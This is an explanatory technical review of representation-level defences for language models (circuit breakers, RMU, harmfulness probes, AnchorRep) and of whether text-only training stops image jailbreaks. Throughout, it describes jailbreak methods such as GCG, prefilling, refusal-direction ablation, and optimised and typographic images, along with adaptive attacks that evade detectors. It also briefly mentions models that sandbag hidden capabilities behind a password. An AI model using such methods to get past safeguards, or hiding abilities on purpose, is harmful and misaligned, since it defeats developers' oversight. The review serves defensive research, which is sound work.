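# Circuit breakers and other representation-level defences, and whether training on text protects against image attacks

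## Background: refusals, jailbreaks and how models take in images

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024 as a defence for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers usually make these models safe by training them to refuse harmful requests. A circuit breaker instead disrupts the internal activity behind harmful output, so that the answer becomes incoherent even after the model has begun to comply.

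Many chatbots now accept pictures as well as text, which gives attackers a second way to get past their safeguards. Later in 2024, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues reported in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* that circuit breakers trained only on text also stopped most attack images on one model, Meta's Chameleon. If that held generally, it would save developers a lot of work, because matched sets of harmful text and harmful images are costly to build and often impractical, according to Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) in *One Modality to Forget Them All*. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and their disagreement concerns details of how these models work.

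### Tokens, layers and representations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes these lists (vectors) through a stack of layers. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on models that handle images and text, describes the two parts of a layer. Self-attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position. After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

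p(t₁, …, tₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A token's representation at a given layer is the vector of activations that the model computes for it there. In Chameleon, for instance, Rando and colleagues work with vectors of 4,096 numbers. A representation from a middle layer reflects not only the word itself but also the surrounding text and whether the model is about to refuse. Circuit breakers are a form of representation engineering, which means reading or changing a model's behaviour by working on its representations instead of its inputs or outputs.

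### Refusal training and why jailbreaks work

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or reward it for refusing, which adjusts its weights until a refusal is the likely response. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that its developers trained it to withhold.

Refusal training can make harmful answers rare without eliminating them. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, and asked for 100 replies to each. For half of the requests, an AI judge found a harmful answer among the replies, though some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

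Refusal training also covers only the kinds of input it included. Wei and colleagues, cited by Balaji and colleagues, called this problem "mismatched generalization". A model gains abilities from its general training that its safety training doesn't cover. For example, it may be able to read a rare language, or words in a photograph, without having been trained to refuse harmful requests in those forms.

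Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in a model's activations that is responsible for refusal, and subtracting it while the model runs switches refusal off. When Rando and colleagues tried this on Chameleon, the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 77.5% to 2.5%. Other attacks target the first few words of the reply instead of the model's internals, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue. Circuit breakers are aimed at this tendency.

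An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change to any number in the input would change the probability of a given reply. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence the model uses and designs the attack to defeat it. An attacker who has the weights can still run a standard attack that ignores the defence, but this is not a very hard test of the model.

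### Attack success rate and its judge

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as decided by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another AI model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write it as a function J that takes a request and a reply and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. If the attacker gets up to K attempts at each of n requests, the formula that Nguyen and colleagues give amounts to this:

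ASR = (number of requests with J = 1 on at least one of the K attempts) / n

A larger K can raise the success rate a lot, even if the attack stays the same. An attack that works 1% of the time on each independent try succeeds at least once in 90 tries about 60% of the time.

J can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data. They tried 50 requests on each of three models and scored the 150 cases in three ways.

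| Judge | Successes out of 150 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching: the reply contains no listed refusal phrase | 144 | 96.0% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 94 | 62.7% |
| An AI judge that rates how specific and convincing the answer is | 4 | 2.7% |

Much of the gap has a dull explanation. The researchers looked at the 50 final replies from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no "I cannot", so keyword matching counts it as a successful attack. (The judges also differed in how they chose among several replies to the same request, so not all of the gap comes from the scoring rule.)

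This problem is acute for defences that scramble a model's internals, because under attack they typically produce gibberish, which contains no refusal phrase either. Rando and colleagues found that their judges sometimes counted broken output from circuit breakers as successful jailbreaks, so they excluded replies with more than 15 special characters. Balaji and colleagues found the same problem with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specified knowledge or behaviour from a model. On one set of replies from an unlearned model, keyword matching gave an ASR of 40.3%, while Meta's safety classifier LlamaGuard gave 13.9%. But LlamaGuard also makes mistakes. In a sample of replies labelled by three people, it missed 49% of those they called unsafe, and 74% of the unsafe ones produced after unlearning.

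*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because another automated judge had already scored every reply in it as a success. Even so, small differences in ASR between papers deserve little weight. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and both do so accurately, and papers on jailbreaks often fail to meet one of these conditions.

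### How images get into a language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Most current designs cut the image into small square patches and turn the patches into vectors, but they differ in where they first combine those vectors with the text. This matters because a defence built into the language model can act on an image only once information from the image has reached the language model.

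The simplest design is that of LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). They built it from the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and the language model Vicuna. A projection matrix W connects the two by turning the encoder's output Z into H = W · Z, a sequence of vectors each with the same dimension as a word embedding. In LLaVA, 576 image patches become 576 visual tokens, which join the text embeddings in one sequence (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024). Image and text are therefore first combined at the input of the language model, and every layer after that processes both. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone, with the encoder and language model frozen, and then trained W and the language model together. According to the *Kelix Technical Report*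 (2026), this chain of encoder, projector and language model has become the dominant design.

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts a narrower channel between the image encoder and the language model. This channel is the Q-Former, a small network with 32 learned query tokens, which are vectors trained to extract useful information from the encoder's output. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers, while a typical encoder produces 257 vectors of 1,024, so about a tenth as many numbers get through. A further layer converts the 32 vectors to the size of text embeddings and places them before the text. Image and text therefore meet at the language model's input, as in LLaVA. Its successor, *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023), also feeds the user's instruction into the Q-Former, so that it can extract the information the instruction calls for. Image and text then meet earlier,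 inside the Q-Former, and the language model receives a summary of the image that already depends on the instruction.

IDEFICS, an open copy of DeepMind's Flamingo, feeds images to the language model through added cross-attention layers instead of placing image tokens in the text sequence. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) explains that this design inserts the new layers between the language model's existing ones, typically one new block after every four existing ones. In these layers, each text position computes a query, compares it with keys computed from the image, and takes in a weighted mix of the matching values. Image information first reaches the text partway up the stack, at the first new layer, and enters again at each later one. This applies only to the first IDEFICS, since Idefics2 joins image and text tokens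 in one sequence, like LLaVA.

LLaVA, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS are adapter-based models, which feed the output of a separate image encoder into an existing language model. Chameleon is an early-fusion model, which means that Meta trained it from the start on image and text tokens in one shared sequence. According to Rando and colleagues, a separate network encodes a picture as 1,024 vectors, then replaces each vector with a discrete token from a fixed vocabulary. Image and text meet at the model's input in both LLaVA and Chameleon, but Chameleon was never a text-only model, and all its layers learned from both kinds of token. Converting the vectors to discrete tokens breaks the chain of gradients from the reply back to the pixels, so an attacker who wants to optimise an image must first find a smooth approximation of this step.

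The terminology in this area is unsettled. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) applies the term "early fusion" to LLaVA and reserves "native" for models trained from scratch. Models of Chameleon's general type can also be built without a fixed set of discrete image tokens. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on continuous patch embeddings interleaved with text. Some designs also drop the pretrained encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) uses the encoder-free front end from Gemma 4 12B Unified, in which each visual token covers 48 by 48 pixels. Results on Chameleon may or may not carry over to these newer models.

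### Three kinds of image attack

An optimised image is one whose pixels an attacker has adjusted by gradient descent to make the model comply. The attack normally needs white-box access, and the image may not show anything recognisable. Gradient methods are far better suited to pixels, whose values vary smoothly, than to text, where there is no halfway point between two words. The text attack usually used for comparison is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model answer it.

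A typographic image shows the harmful request as written words and usually comes with a harmless text prompt. Making one requires no gradients or special access. Balaji and colleagues, who tested 90 such images, rank people who can send them among the weakest attackers considered in research on these models.

In the remaining kind of attack, the picture's meaning combines with the text to make a harmful request that neither has to state outright. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) included such attacks in its tests on six leading models. Rando and colleagues deliberately excluded them and used only harmful instructions that text alone can fully express.

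Each of these attacks poses a different problem for a defence trained on text. In Rando and colleagues' attack with an optimised image, the prompt still contains the harmful request in ordinary words, and the image only pushes the model towards answering it. With a typographic image, the model has to recognise the words in the picture before there is any harmful request to react to. When the harm lies in the combination of image and text, there may be no wording that resembles the training examples. A defence's success against optimised images is therefore weak evidence that it will work against the other kinds of attack.

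### What "transfer" refers to

Whether training on text protects against image attacks is a question about cross-modal transfer, which is the effect that a defence trained on one kind of input, such as text, has on inputs of another kind, such as images. The literature also uses "transfer" in several other senses, which are easy to confuse.

A defence trained against one attack method may also work against another, for example from hand-written jailbreaks to GCG, both of which use text. It may also carry over to another category of harm, so that training on requests about weapons also blocks requests about fraud. Neither implies cross-modal transfer, where a defence trained on text also works on images. A circuit breaker could stop every known text attack and still fail against an image attack, or it could stop image attacks about weapons but not about fraud.

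Attacks can also transfer, but researchers use the term in two ways. Chouldechova and colleagues use "transfer attack" to mean an attack developed on one model and used against another. Rando and colleagues use the same phrase for an image optimised on one set of requests and tried on new ones against the same model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls an image "universal" if it works across requests and "transferable" if it works across models. Rando and colleagues' images worked on new requests but failed on other models, whereas the 2026 paper presents an image intended to work across both. If such images become reliable, attackers will no longer need the target model's weights, and an optimised image will be nearly as easy to use as a typographic one.

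## How circuit breakers change a model's internal representations

Whether a defence trained on text can stop an image attack depends first on what the defence changes inside the model. Circuit breakers combine two earlier ideas. Researchers can find a concept such as honesty in a model's activations and alter the model's behaviour by changing those activations. Training can also scramble the activations on chosen subjects while leaving them almost unchanged on everything else.

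### Reading and controlling representations

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) divided the field into reading and control. To read a concept such as honesty, researchers run the model on pairs of inputs that differ mainly in that concept, record the activations, and subtract one input's activations from the other's. The direction in which these differences vary most is the "reading vector" v. The dot product of v with a new representation gives a score for the concept. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

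On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a reading vector for truthfulness picked the right answer about 70% of the time on the largest Llama 2 chat model. The standard method, which scores each answer by the probability the model assigns to it, was right 30% of the time. So a model's representations can contain information that doesn't appear in its output.

Control means changing the representations. The simplest way is to add v to the activations while the model runs, but this shifts the activations for every input in the same direction. A better way is to run each input under two opposing prompts and use the difference between the resulting representations, but this requires extra computation for every input. To avoid that, the 2023 paper also introduced low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), which builds the change into the model during training. A frozen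 copy of the model supplies a target representation, and training adjusts a second copy until its representations come close to the target.

LoRRA trains only small additions to the model, called low-rank adapters. An adapter keeps a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 32 has 262,144, less than 2% as many. After training, developers can merge the adapters into the weights, so the model runs as fast as before. Circuit breakers also train low-rank adapters, but with a different target.

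### RMU, the direct ancestor

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) applied this approach to dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks from a model without damaging the rest. They trained it on a "forget" set of biology papers and code repositories and a "retain" set of Wikipedia text. Let h be a token's representation in the frozen original at some layer, and h′ its representation in the model under training. The losses, averaged over tokens, are:

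L_forget = ‖h′ − c·u‖²

L_retain = ‖h′ − h‖²

Here u is a random vector of length 1, fixed throughout training, and c is a constant that sets the target vector's length. L_forget pulls every representation of hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, while L_retain keeps representations of ordinary text where they were. Training minimises L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets the balance between the two losses.

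Li and colleagues tested the result with four-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%. Zephyr-7B, an open model, dropped from 63.7% to 31.2% on biosecurity, but only from 58.1% to 57.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

*unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, examined this model's internals. On hazardous prompts, the length of the activations jumped at the layer where the training had applied its loss, and the model replied with gibberish. The note describes this as flooding the model with "junk". According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, pushing representations towards a random target makes the model less confident in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

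Li and colleagues also found that RMU removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single token from the forget set can make an RMU-trained model misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes a successor to RMU, which it criticises for disturbing all features of a representation alike.

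### What goes into the training sets

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) extended RMU from hazardous knowledge to harmful output in general. Its main method, representation rerouting (RR), also uses two sets of text.

The harmful set contains short harmful requests and answers that comply with them, written by an uncensored language model across many categories. It excludes examples that closely resembled anything in HarmBench, the benchmark planned for testing. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, as well as harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama-3-8B, which already had strong refusal training, it also contains refusals.

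When a model with strong refusal training reads a harmful request, its activations may reflect the refusal it is about to give, and circuit-breaker training would then disrupt those activations instead of the ones that lead to harmful answers. Zou and colleagues avoided this by deleting the request from some training examples and keeping only the harmful answer. On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the average attack success rate over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell only from 8.1 to 8.0.

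Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered the attack success rate further, to 0.6%, but also lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.7.

The harmful set used to train circuit breakers contains harmful answers, often with no request, and none of the jailbreaks used in the tests, so it is imprecise to say that they are "trained on text attacks". Apart from the tests, Zou and colleagues used attacks only to choose their settings, and took these ready-made from HarmBench's validation set. Adversarial training, by contrast, trains a model against specific attacks. Zou and colleagues reason that the representations behind a harmful answer don't depend on which attack produced it, so the training data has to cover the possible harms rather than the possible attacks.

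### Representation rerouting, step by step

Training starts with two identical copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other has low-rank adapters. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of harmful text and a batch of retain text.
2. Run both copies on both batches and record the representations at the chosen layers.
3. On the harmful text, compute the rerouting loss, which is high when the two copies' representations point the same way.
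4. On the retain text, compute the retain loss, which is the distance between the two copies' representations.
5. Adjust the adapters to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

With h for the frozen copy and h′ for the copy in training, the losses are:

L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

L_r = ‖h − h′‖

L = c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

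An example with two numbers per vector, instead of thousands, shows how this works. Suppose that the frozen copy represents a token of a harmful answer as (3, 4), which has length 5. The copy in training starts at the same place, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. Suppose that training then moves its vector to (5, 0):

cos = (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 15/25 = 0.6

The loss is now 0.6, so training continues to change the representation. At (4, −3) the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, and the loss is zero. Moving to (0, −5) would give a cosine of −0.8, but ReLU also turns this into zero, so the loss would not fall any further.

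The loss depends only on the new vector's direction. If the original vector is (3, 4), stretching it to (6, 8) doesn't reduce the loss, while (4, −3) and (8, −6) satisfy it equally well. Any direction at right angles to the original satisfies the loss, and a space of 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 independent directions of this kind. This freedom is the main difference from RMU, which sends all hazardous text to one fixed point and needs careful tuning of how far away that point is.

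The retain loss is stricter. If a harmless token's representation moves from (3, 4) to (3, 3.5), the loss is 0.5, and it falls to zero only if the representation returns to exactly (3, 4).

The weights of the two losses change over the course of training. At step t out of T:

c_s = α(1 − t/2T)

c_r = αt/2T

For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and T = 150, which gives these values:

| Step | Rerouting weight c_s | Retain weight c_r |
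|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.97 | 0.03 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 |

Training thus begins almost entirely with disruption and gradually gives more weight to preserving ordinary behaviour, until the two weights are equal at the end. The two losses may still count unequally then, because the rerouting loss can't exceed 1, while the retain loss is a distance and has no upper limit.

Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in all layers up to the 20th. Training took 20 minutes on a single A100 GPU. Adversarial training takes much more compute because it has to generate new attacks during training.

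### What happens when a circuit breaker triggers

Zou and colleagues began Llama-3-8B's reply with the opening words of a harmful answer, then compared the model's representations with and without circuit breakers. The representations differed little at layer 5. From layer 10 onwards, their cosine similarity changed sharply while the model was still reading the supplied words.

The vectors' lengths often rose steeply too, although the loss doesn't control length. RMU's activations also grow, but RMU trains them to match a long vector. With rerouting, the growth is a side effect that the paper doesn't explain.

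The circuit breaker can also trigger later, after the model has started writing, as happened on Mistral-7B when the researchers disguised the key word by putting hyphens between its letters. They report that a model under attack commonly begins a harmful answer, then lapses into meaningless text before it reveals anything useful. These observations come from a handful of examples, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't show how often it triggers in time.

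A model that produces incoherent output may still have the underlying ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applied rerouting to models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original model's ceiling, and removing the adapter undid the rerouting. "Unlearning" is therefore a doubtful name for this family of methods. In a comment on the research note about RMU, someone who worked on the RMU paper said that "circuit breaking" might be a better description of RMU.

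### Results against text attacks

Zou and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench in nine settings with attacks and one without. They used an AI classifier to judge the replies and checked its judgements by hand. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after training with representation rerouting (RR).

| Attack | What the attacker does or can access | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
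|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sends the plain request | 12.4% → 1.2% | 57.8% → 4.9% |
| Manual | Sends jailbreaks written by people | 8.3% → 0.0% | 77.4% → 6.8% |
| AutoDAN | Searches for fluent jailbreaks using the model's output probabilities | 3.7% → 0.0% | 93.4% → 0.0% |
| TAP-T | Sends jailbreaks developed on another model | 17.4% → 2.1% | 85.8% → 17.5% |
| PAIR | Has a second AI model rewrite the request repeatedly | 18.7% → 7.5% | 69.5% → 23.3% |
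| GCG | Uses gradients to find a string of tokens | 44.5% → 2.5% | 88.7% → 11.2% |
| Multilingual | Translates the request into one of six languages | 19.3% → 3.5% | 34.1% → 7.3% |
| Prefilling | Supplies the first words of the reply | 84.9% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 4.9% |
| Input embedding | Optimises the input vectors directly | 80.4% → 9.6% | 92.1% → 15.7% |
| RepE | Alters activations while the model runs | 91.2% → 8.7% | 73.7% → 6.2% |
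| Average | | 38.1% → 3.8% | 76.7% → 9.8% |

Prefilling is probably the most informative row, because circuit breakers are meant to work once a harmful reply has begun. The average is less informative for Llama-3-8B, because refusal training had already stopped most of the weaker attacks. GCG, prefilling, input embedding and RepE account for nearly four-fifths of the original 38.1% average.

PAIR was the most successful attack on the defended Mistral-7B, with a success rate of 23.3%. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that repeatedly rewriting the prompt leads to answers that look less like the examples in the harmful set.

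The comparison with adversarial training supports training on harmful answers rather than on attacks. Zou and colleagues included a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had trained against GCG. GCG succeeded against this model 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the circuit-breaker model. But PAIR succeeded against it 59.9% of the time and TAP-T 68.7%, and the model's average ASR was 31.7%.

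These results all come from the developers' own tests in 2024, and outside researchers later had much more success attacking the defence with a modified input-embedding attack. The paper also covers AI agents and a vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT, for which the training data included images as well as text.

### The cost to ordinary users

Circuit breakers had little effect on standard benchmark scores. Llama-3-8B went from 8.05 to 8.00 on MT-Bench and from 68.8% to 68.3% on average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Its largest drop on any of the six was 1.8 points, on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Mistral-7B's average stayed at 65.4%, whereas the version trained against GCG averaged 61.2%.

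Refusals of harmless requests rose more noticeably. Zou and colleagues tested 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and counted both refusals and gibberish as failures. The failure rate on Llama-3-8B nearly tripled, from 2.2% (11 requests) to 6.2% (31 requests), an increase that developers would be unlikely to welcome. On Mistral-7B it rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. Both circuit-breaker models were still fairly permissive compared with Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, which refused 20.6% of the requests.

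Harder tests have since given much worse results. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) used the 1,320 prompts of OR-Bench Hard, which are harmless but sound suspicious. It introduced the "benign garble rate", the share of these prompts that get an incoherent reply. With circuit breakers, the rate was 77.1% for Llama-3-8B and 22.1% for Mistral-7B, while the undefended models never produced garbled replies.

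With circuit breakers, the share of prompts that Llama-3-8B refused fell from 66.0% to 17.4%, because the model now answered most prompts with gibberish. A test that counted only refusals would have shown this as an improvement. Keyword matching is unreliable for measuring attacks because it also fails to distinguish gibberish from a real answer.

Wertheizer and colleagues measured the 77.1% on a version they trained themselves, not on the model that Zou and colleagues released. They used different data and applied the loss to layers 18 to 30 instead of 10 and 20, so the settings may be partly to blame. Their figures for Mistral-7B are also inconsistent, since a table of sample failures gives a garble rate of 83.1%. Still, the general pattern is plausible. A loss that disrupts representations of harmful text is most likely to go wrong on harmless prompts that resemble the harmful set, and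 OR-Bench Hard prompts are much closer to that set than most ordinary WildChat requests are.

Wertheizer and colleagues had good reason to train their own version, because the released Llama-3-8B checkpoint (the saved weights and settings) scored suspiciously well on MT-Bench. They measured its score at 7.20, against 6.44 for the undefended model and 6.24 for their retrained one. They trace the difference to a setting for the marker that ends the model's turn. In 120 of 160 replies, the released model continued past the end of its turn and invented further turns of conversation, and the AI judge rewarded the extra length. In one case the released and undefended models wrote identical code, but the judge gave the released model 9 out of 10 and the undefended one 5.

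This error doesn't affect the rerouting loss itself, and the retrained version also stopped the attacks in their main test. But anyone who has used the released checkpoint as evidence that circuit breakers don't reduce helpfulness may have measured the effect of this error instead. The error also means that two papers reporting results for "circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B" may have tested models that behave quite differently.

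### Would a random target work as well?

Besides rerouting representations, Zou and colleagues tried disrupting them with the RMU loss and with a variant that draws a new random vector with positive entries at every step. They kept the rest of the method the same and averaged the attack success rate over six attacks.

| Loss | Llama-3-8B: ASR | Llama-3-8B: MT-Bench | Mistral-7B: ASR | Mistral-7B: MT-Bench |
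|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (fixed random target) | training failed | training failed | 2.8% | 7.1 |
| New random target each step | 9.7% | 8.0 | 6.1% | 7.4 |
| Rerouting | 2.5% | 8.0 | 7.0% | 7.5 |

Rerouting was clearly best on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, both random targets stopped more attacks than rerouting did, but they somewhat reduced conversation quality. The argument for the cosine loss is therefore that it works on both models with little tuning, though it doesn't always give the strongest protection.

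Wertheizer and colleagues later ran RMU with its standard settings on the same model, Mistral-7B. GCG still succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 77% with no defence. The two papers used different data and attacks, but the large gap between their results suggests that RMU's success depends heavily on how its settings are tuned.

### Probes that read without rewriting

A developer could also monitor the representations without changing them. Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers, called harmfulness probes, to tell activations on the harmful set from activations on the retain set. The probe checks every token as the model writes. If it flags one, the system stops and replaces the answer with a refusal message. The researchers set the threshold so that the probes would reject about as many harmless WildChat requests as the circuit-breaker models did.

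Averaged over five settings, the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B was 32.6% with no added defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural-network probe, and 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 80.6%, 19.0%, 14.3% and 11.2%, although manual jailbreaks and the input-embedding attack succeeded less often against the neural-network probe than against rerouting.

Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from monitoring the whole answer for signs of harm, and less from rewriting the representations. With probes, the user also gets a clear refusal instead of gibberish. The two methods can work together, because a probe could detect the jump in activations when a circuit breaker triggers.

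The comparison favours the probes in one respect, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, because the attackers didn't know about the probe and made no attempt to fool it. Such knowledge can make attacks much more successful. JBShield, another detector that reads representations, had a reported ASR of 0% against standard GCG, but *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) raised this to as much as 53.4% with an attack designed around its detection rule. A low false alarm rate also doesn't prove that a detector is precise. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), JBShield wrongly rejected only 1 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while the safety classifier Llama Guard rejected 33, but the paper attributes the difference to JBShield's more permissive rules.

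Circuit breakers are part of the model's weights, whereas a probe is a separate component that has to run alongside the model, so someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. This difference hardly matters for a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

*NeuroArmor* (2026) falls between the two approaches. It compares a prompt's internal representation with those of safe variants of the same prompt, and intervenes only if the difference exceeds a threshold. This should leave most harmless prompts unaffected, but the paper reports that the threshold is still difficult to set for borderline harmless requests.

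### AnchorRep and other successors

More recent methods keep the adapters and the frozen copy but change the target. AnchorRep is meant to defend against attacks that someone develops on one open model and uses on another. Wertheizer and colleagues found that, within a model family, such attacks transfer more often between models whose representations have a similar structure. They therefore train a model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second model, the "anchor".

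AnchorRep measures the similarity between two models' representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares two tables, one for each model, that record how similar the model's representations are for each pair of prompts. A score of 1 means the tables have the same structure, and 0 means they have none in common. AnchorRep lowers CKA on harmful prompts while other losses keep harmless representations and outputs close to the original. Another loss pushes the representations of harmful prompts towards the model's own refusal direction, so unlike rerouting, AnchorRep specifies where they should go.

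The paper compared AnchorRep with circuit breakers, RMU and two methods from 2025, RepBend and CRL (contrastive representation learning), which also train on a model's representations. The attacks were GCG strings developed on 19 other models, or 18 for AnchorRep, because the anchor is excluded. The last column shows the change in refusals on OR-Bench Hard in percentage points.

| Model | Defence | ASR of transferred attacks | Garbled harmless replies | Change in refusals |
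|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breakers | 0% | 77.1% | −48.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 1.0% | 0.1% | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | RepBend | 1.0% | 0.1% | +9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | CRL | 0.1% | 28.4% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | AnchorRep | 1.1% | 0% | −7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Circuit breakers | 1.0% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | RMU | 33.9% | 0.4% | +0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | RepBend | 1.9% | 10.0% | +9.9 |
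| Mistral-7B | CRL | 1.8% | 33.6% | +17.6 |
| Mistral-7B | AnchorRep | 1.0% | 0% | +4.1 |

The Llama-3-8B results are weak evidence about security, because only about 2.5% of these attacks worked on the undefended model. Mistral-7B is a better test, since about 36% worked on it without a defence. There, AnchorRep stopped as many attacks as circuit breakers did, without garbling any output. This is a good result, but the comparison slightly favoured AnchorRep, because Wertheizer and colleagues chose its anchor and the weight of its main loss separately for each model, while mostly running the other defences on their published recipes.

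It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the CKA loss, which the paper presents as the core of the method. When the researchers removed only that loss on Mistral-7B, the transferred attacks still failed every time, but the model refused more harmless prompts. Its refusal rate on those prompts was 32.4 percentage points above the undefended model's, compared with 4.1 points when the loss was included. The push towards refusal may therefore be enough to stop these attacks, and the CKA loss may mainly keep the model from refusing harmless prompts.

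## The case that a defence trained on text also covers images

A circuit breaker trained only on text can protect against attack images only through something that text and images share inside the model. Two papers from 2024 argue that they share enough for this to work. Zou and colleagues argue that if a defence targets harmful answers, its developers don't have to anticipate the inputs that produce them. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues add that the language model is the place to intervene because every input to a vision-language model passes through it.

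### Covering the answers instead of the attacks

People can ask for something harmful in many ways, and images add more. Harmful answers vary less, because instructions for making a particular weapon have much the same content however someone asks for them. Zou and colleagues claim that the representation behind a harmful answer is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". If so, even an attack that nobody has thought of yet will trigger the circuit breaker, as long as the training data covered the harm.

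They also point out that a model writes its answer in many steps, so an attacker has to keep control throughout, and the defence gets another chance to trigger at each step. If a circuit breaker had an independent 5% chance of triggering at each token, a harmful answer would get through 50 tokens only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). But the chances aren't independent, because the same image influences every step, and an image that stops the breaker from triggering at one token may well do so at the next.

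The argument applies only to harmful content. If an attacker alters a photo so that the model calls a cat a dog, the answer isn't harmful, and Zou and colleagues accept that circuit breakers offer no protection.

### The language model as a bottleneck

Chakraborty and colleagues start from the structure of models like LLaVA. Let V be the image encoder, P the projection layer and L the language model. The answer to a text with embeddings e and an image x is then:

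answer = L(e, P(V(x)))

Only the language model, L, generates text, and the paper describes all inputs as "fused into the language space", so a change to L can affect the answer to any input. This matters more as developers add audio and video, because each new kind of input multiplies the combinations an attacker can try, while developers still have only one language model to defend.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this idea with unlearning instead of circuit breakers. Their training makes harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, without setting any target for the representations. They give a similar explanation of why it should work, which is that the model learns to turn away from harmful text already in its context, however it got there.

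Although everything passes through L, a defence trained on text might not cover images. L has thousands of dimensions at every layer, and it might process harmful content from an image in dimensions that training on text never changed.

Early fusion makes this less likely, because the same weights learned to predict both image and text tokens from the start of training. This fits the finding that a text-only circuit breaker stopped most attack images on Chameleon. But shared weights don't guarantee shared mechanisms, as Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*.

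### The premises

Put together, the two arguments come to this:

1. The harmful answer is text, whether the attack used text or an image.
2. The model represents that answer in much the same way in both cases.
3. The circuit breaker acts where that representation forms.
4. The attacker can't reach the same answer through other representations.

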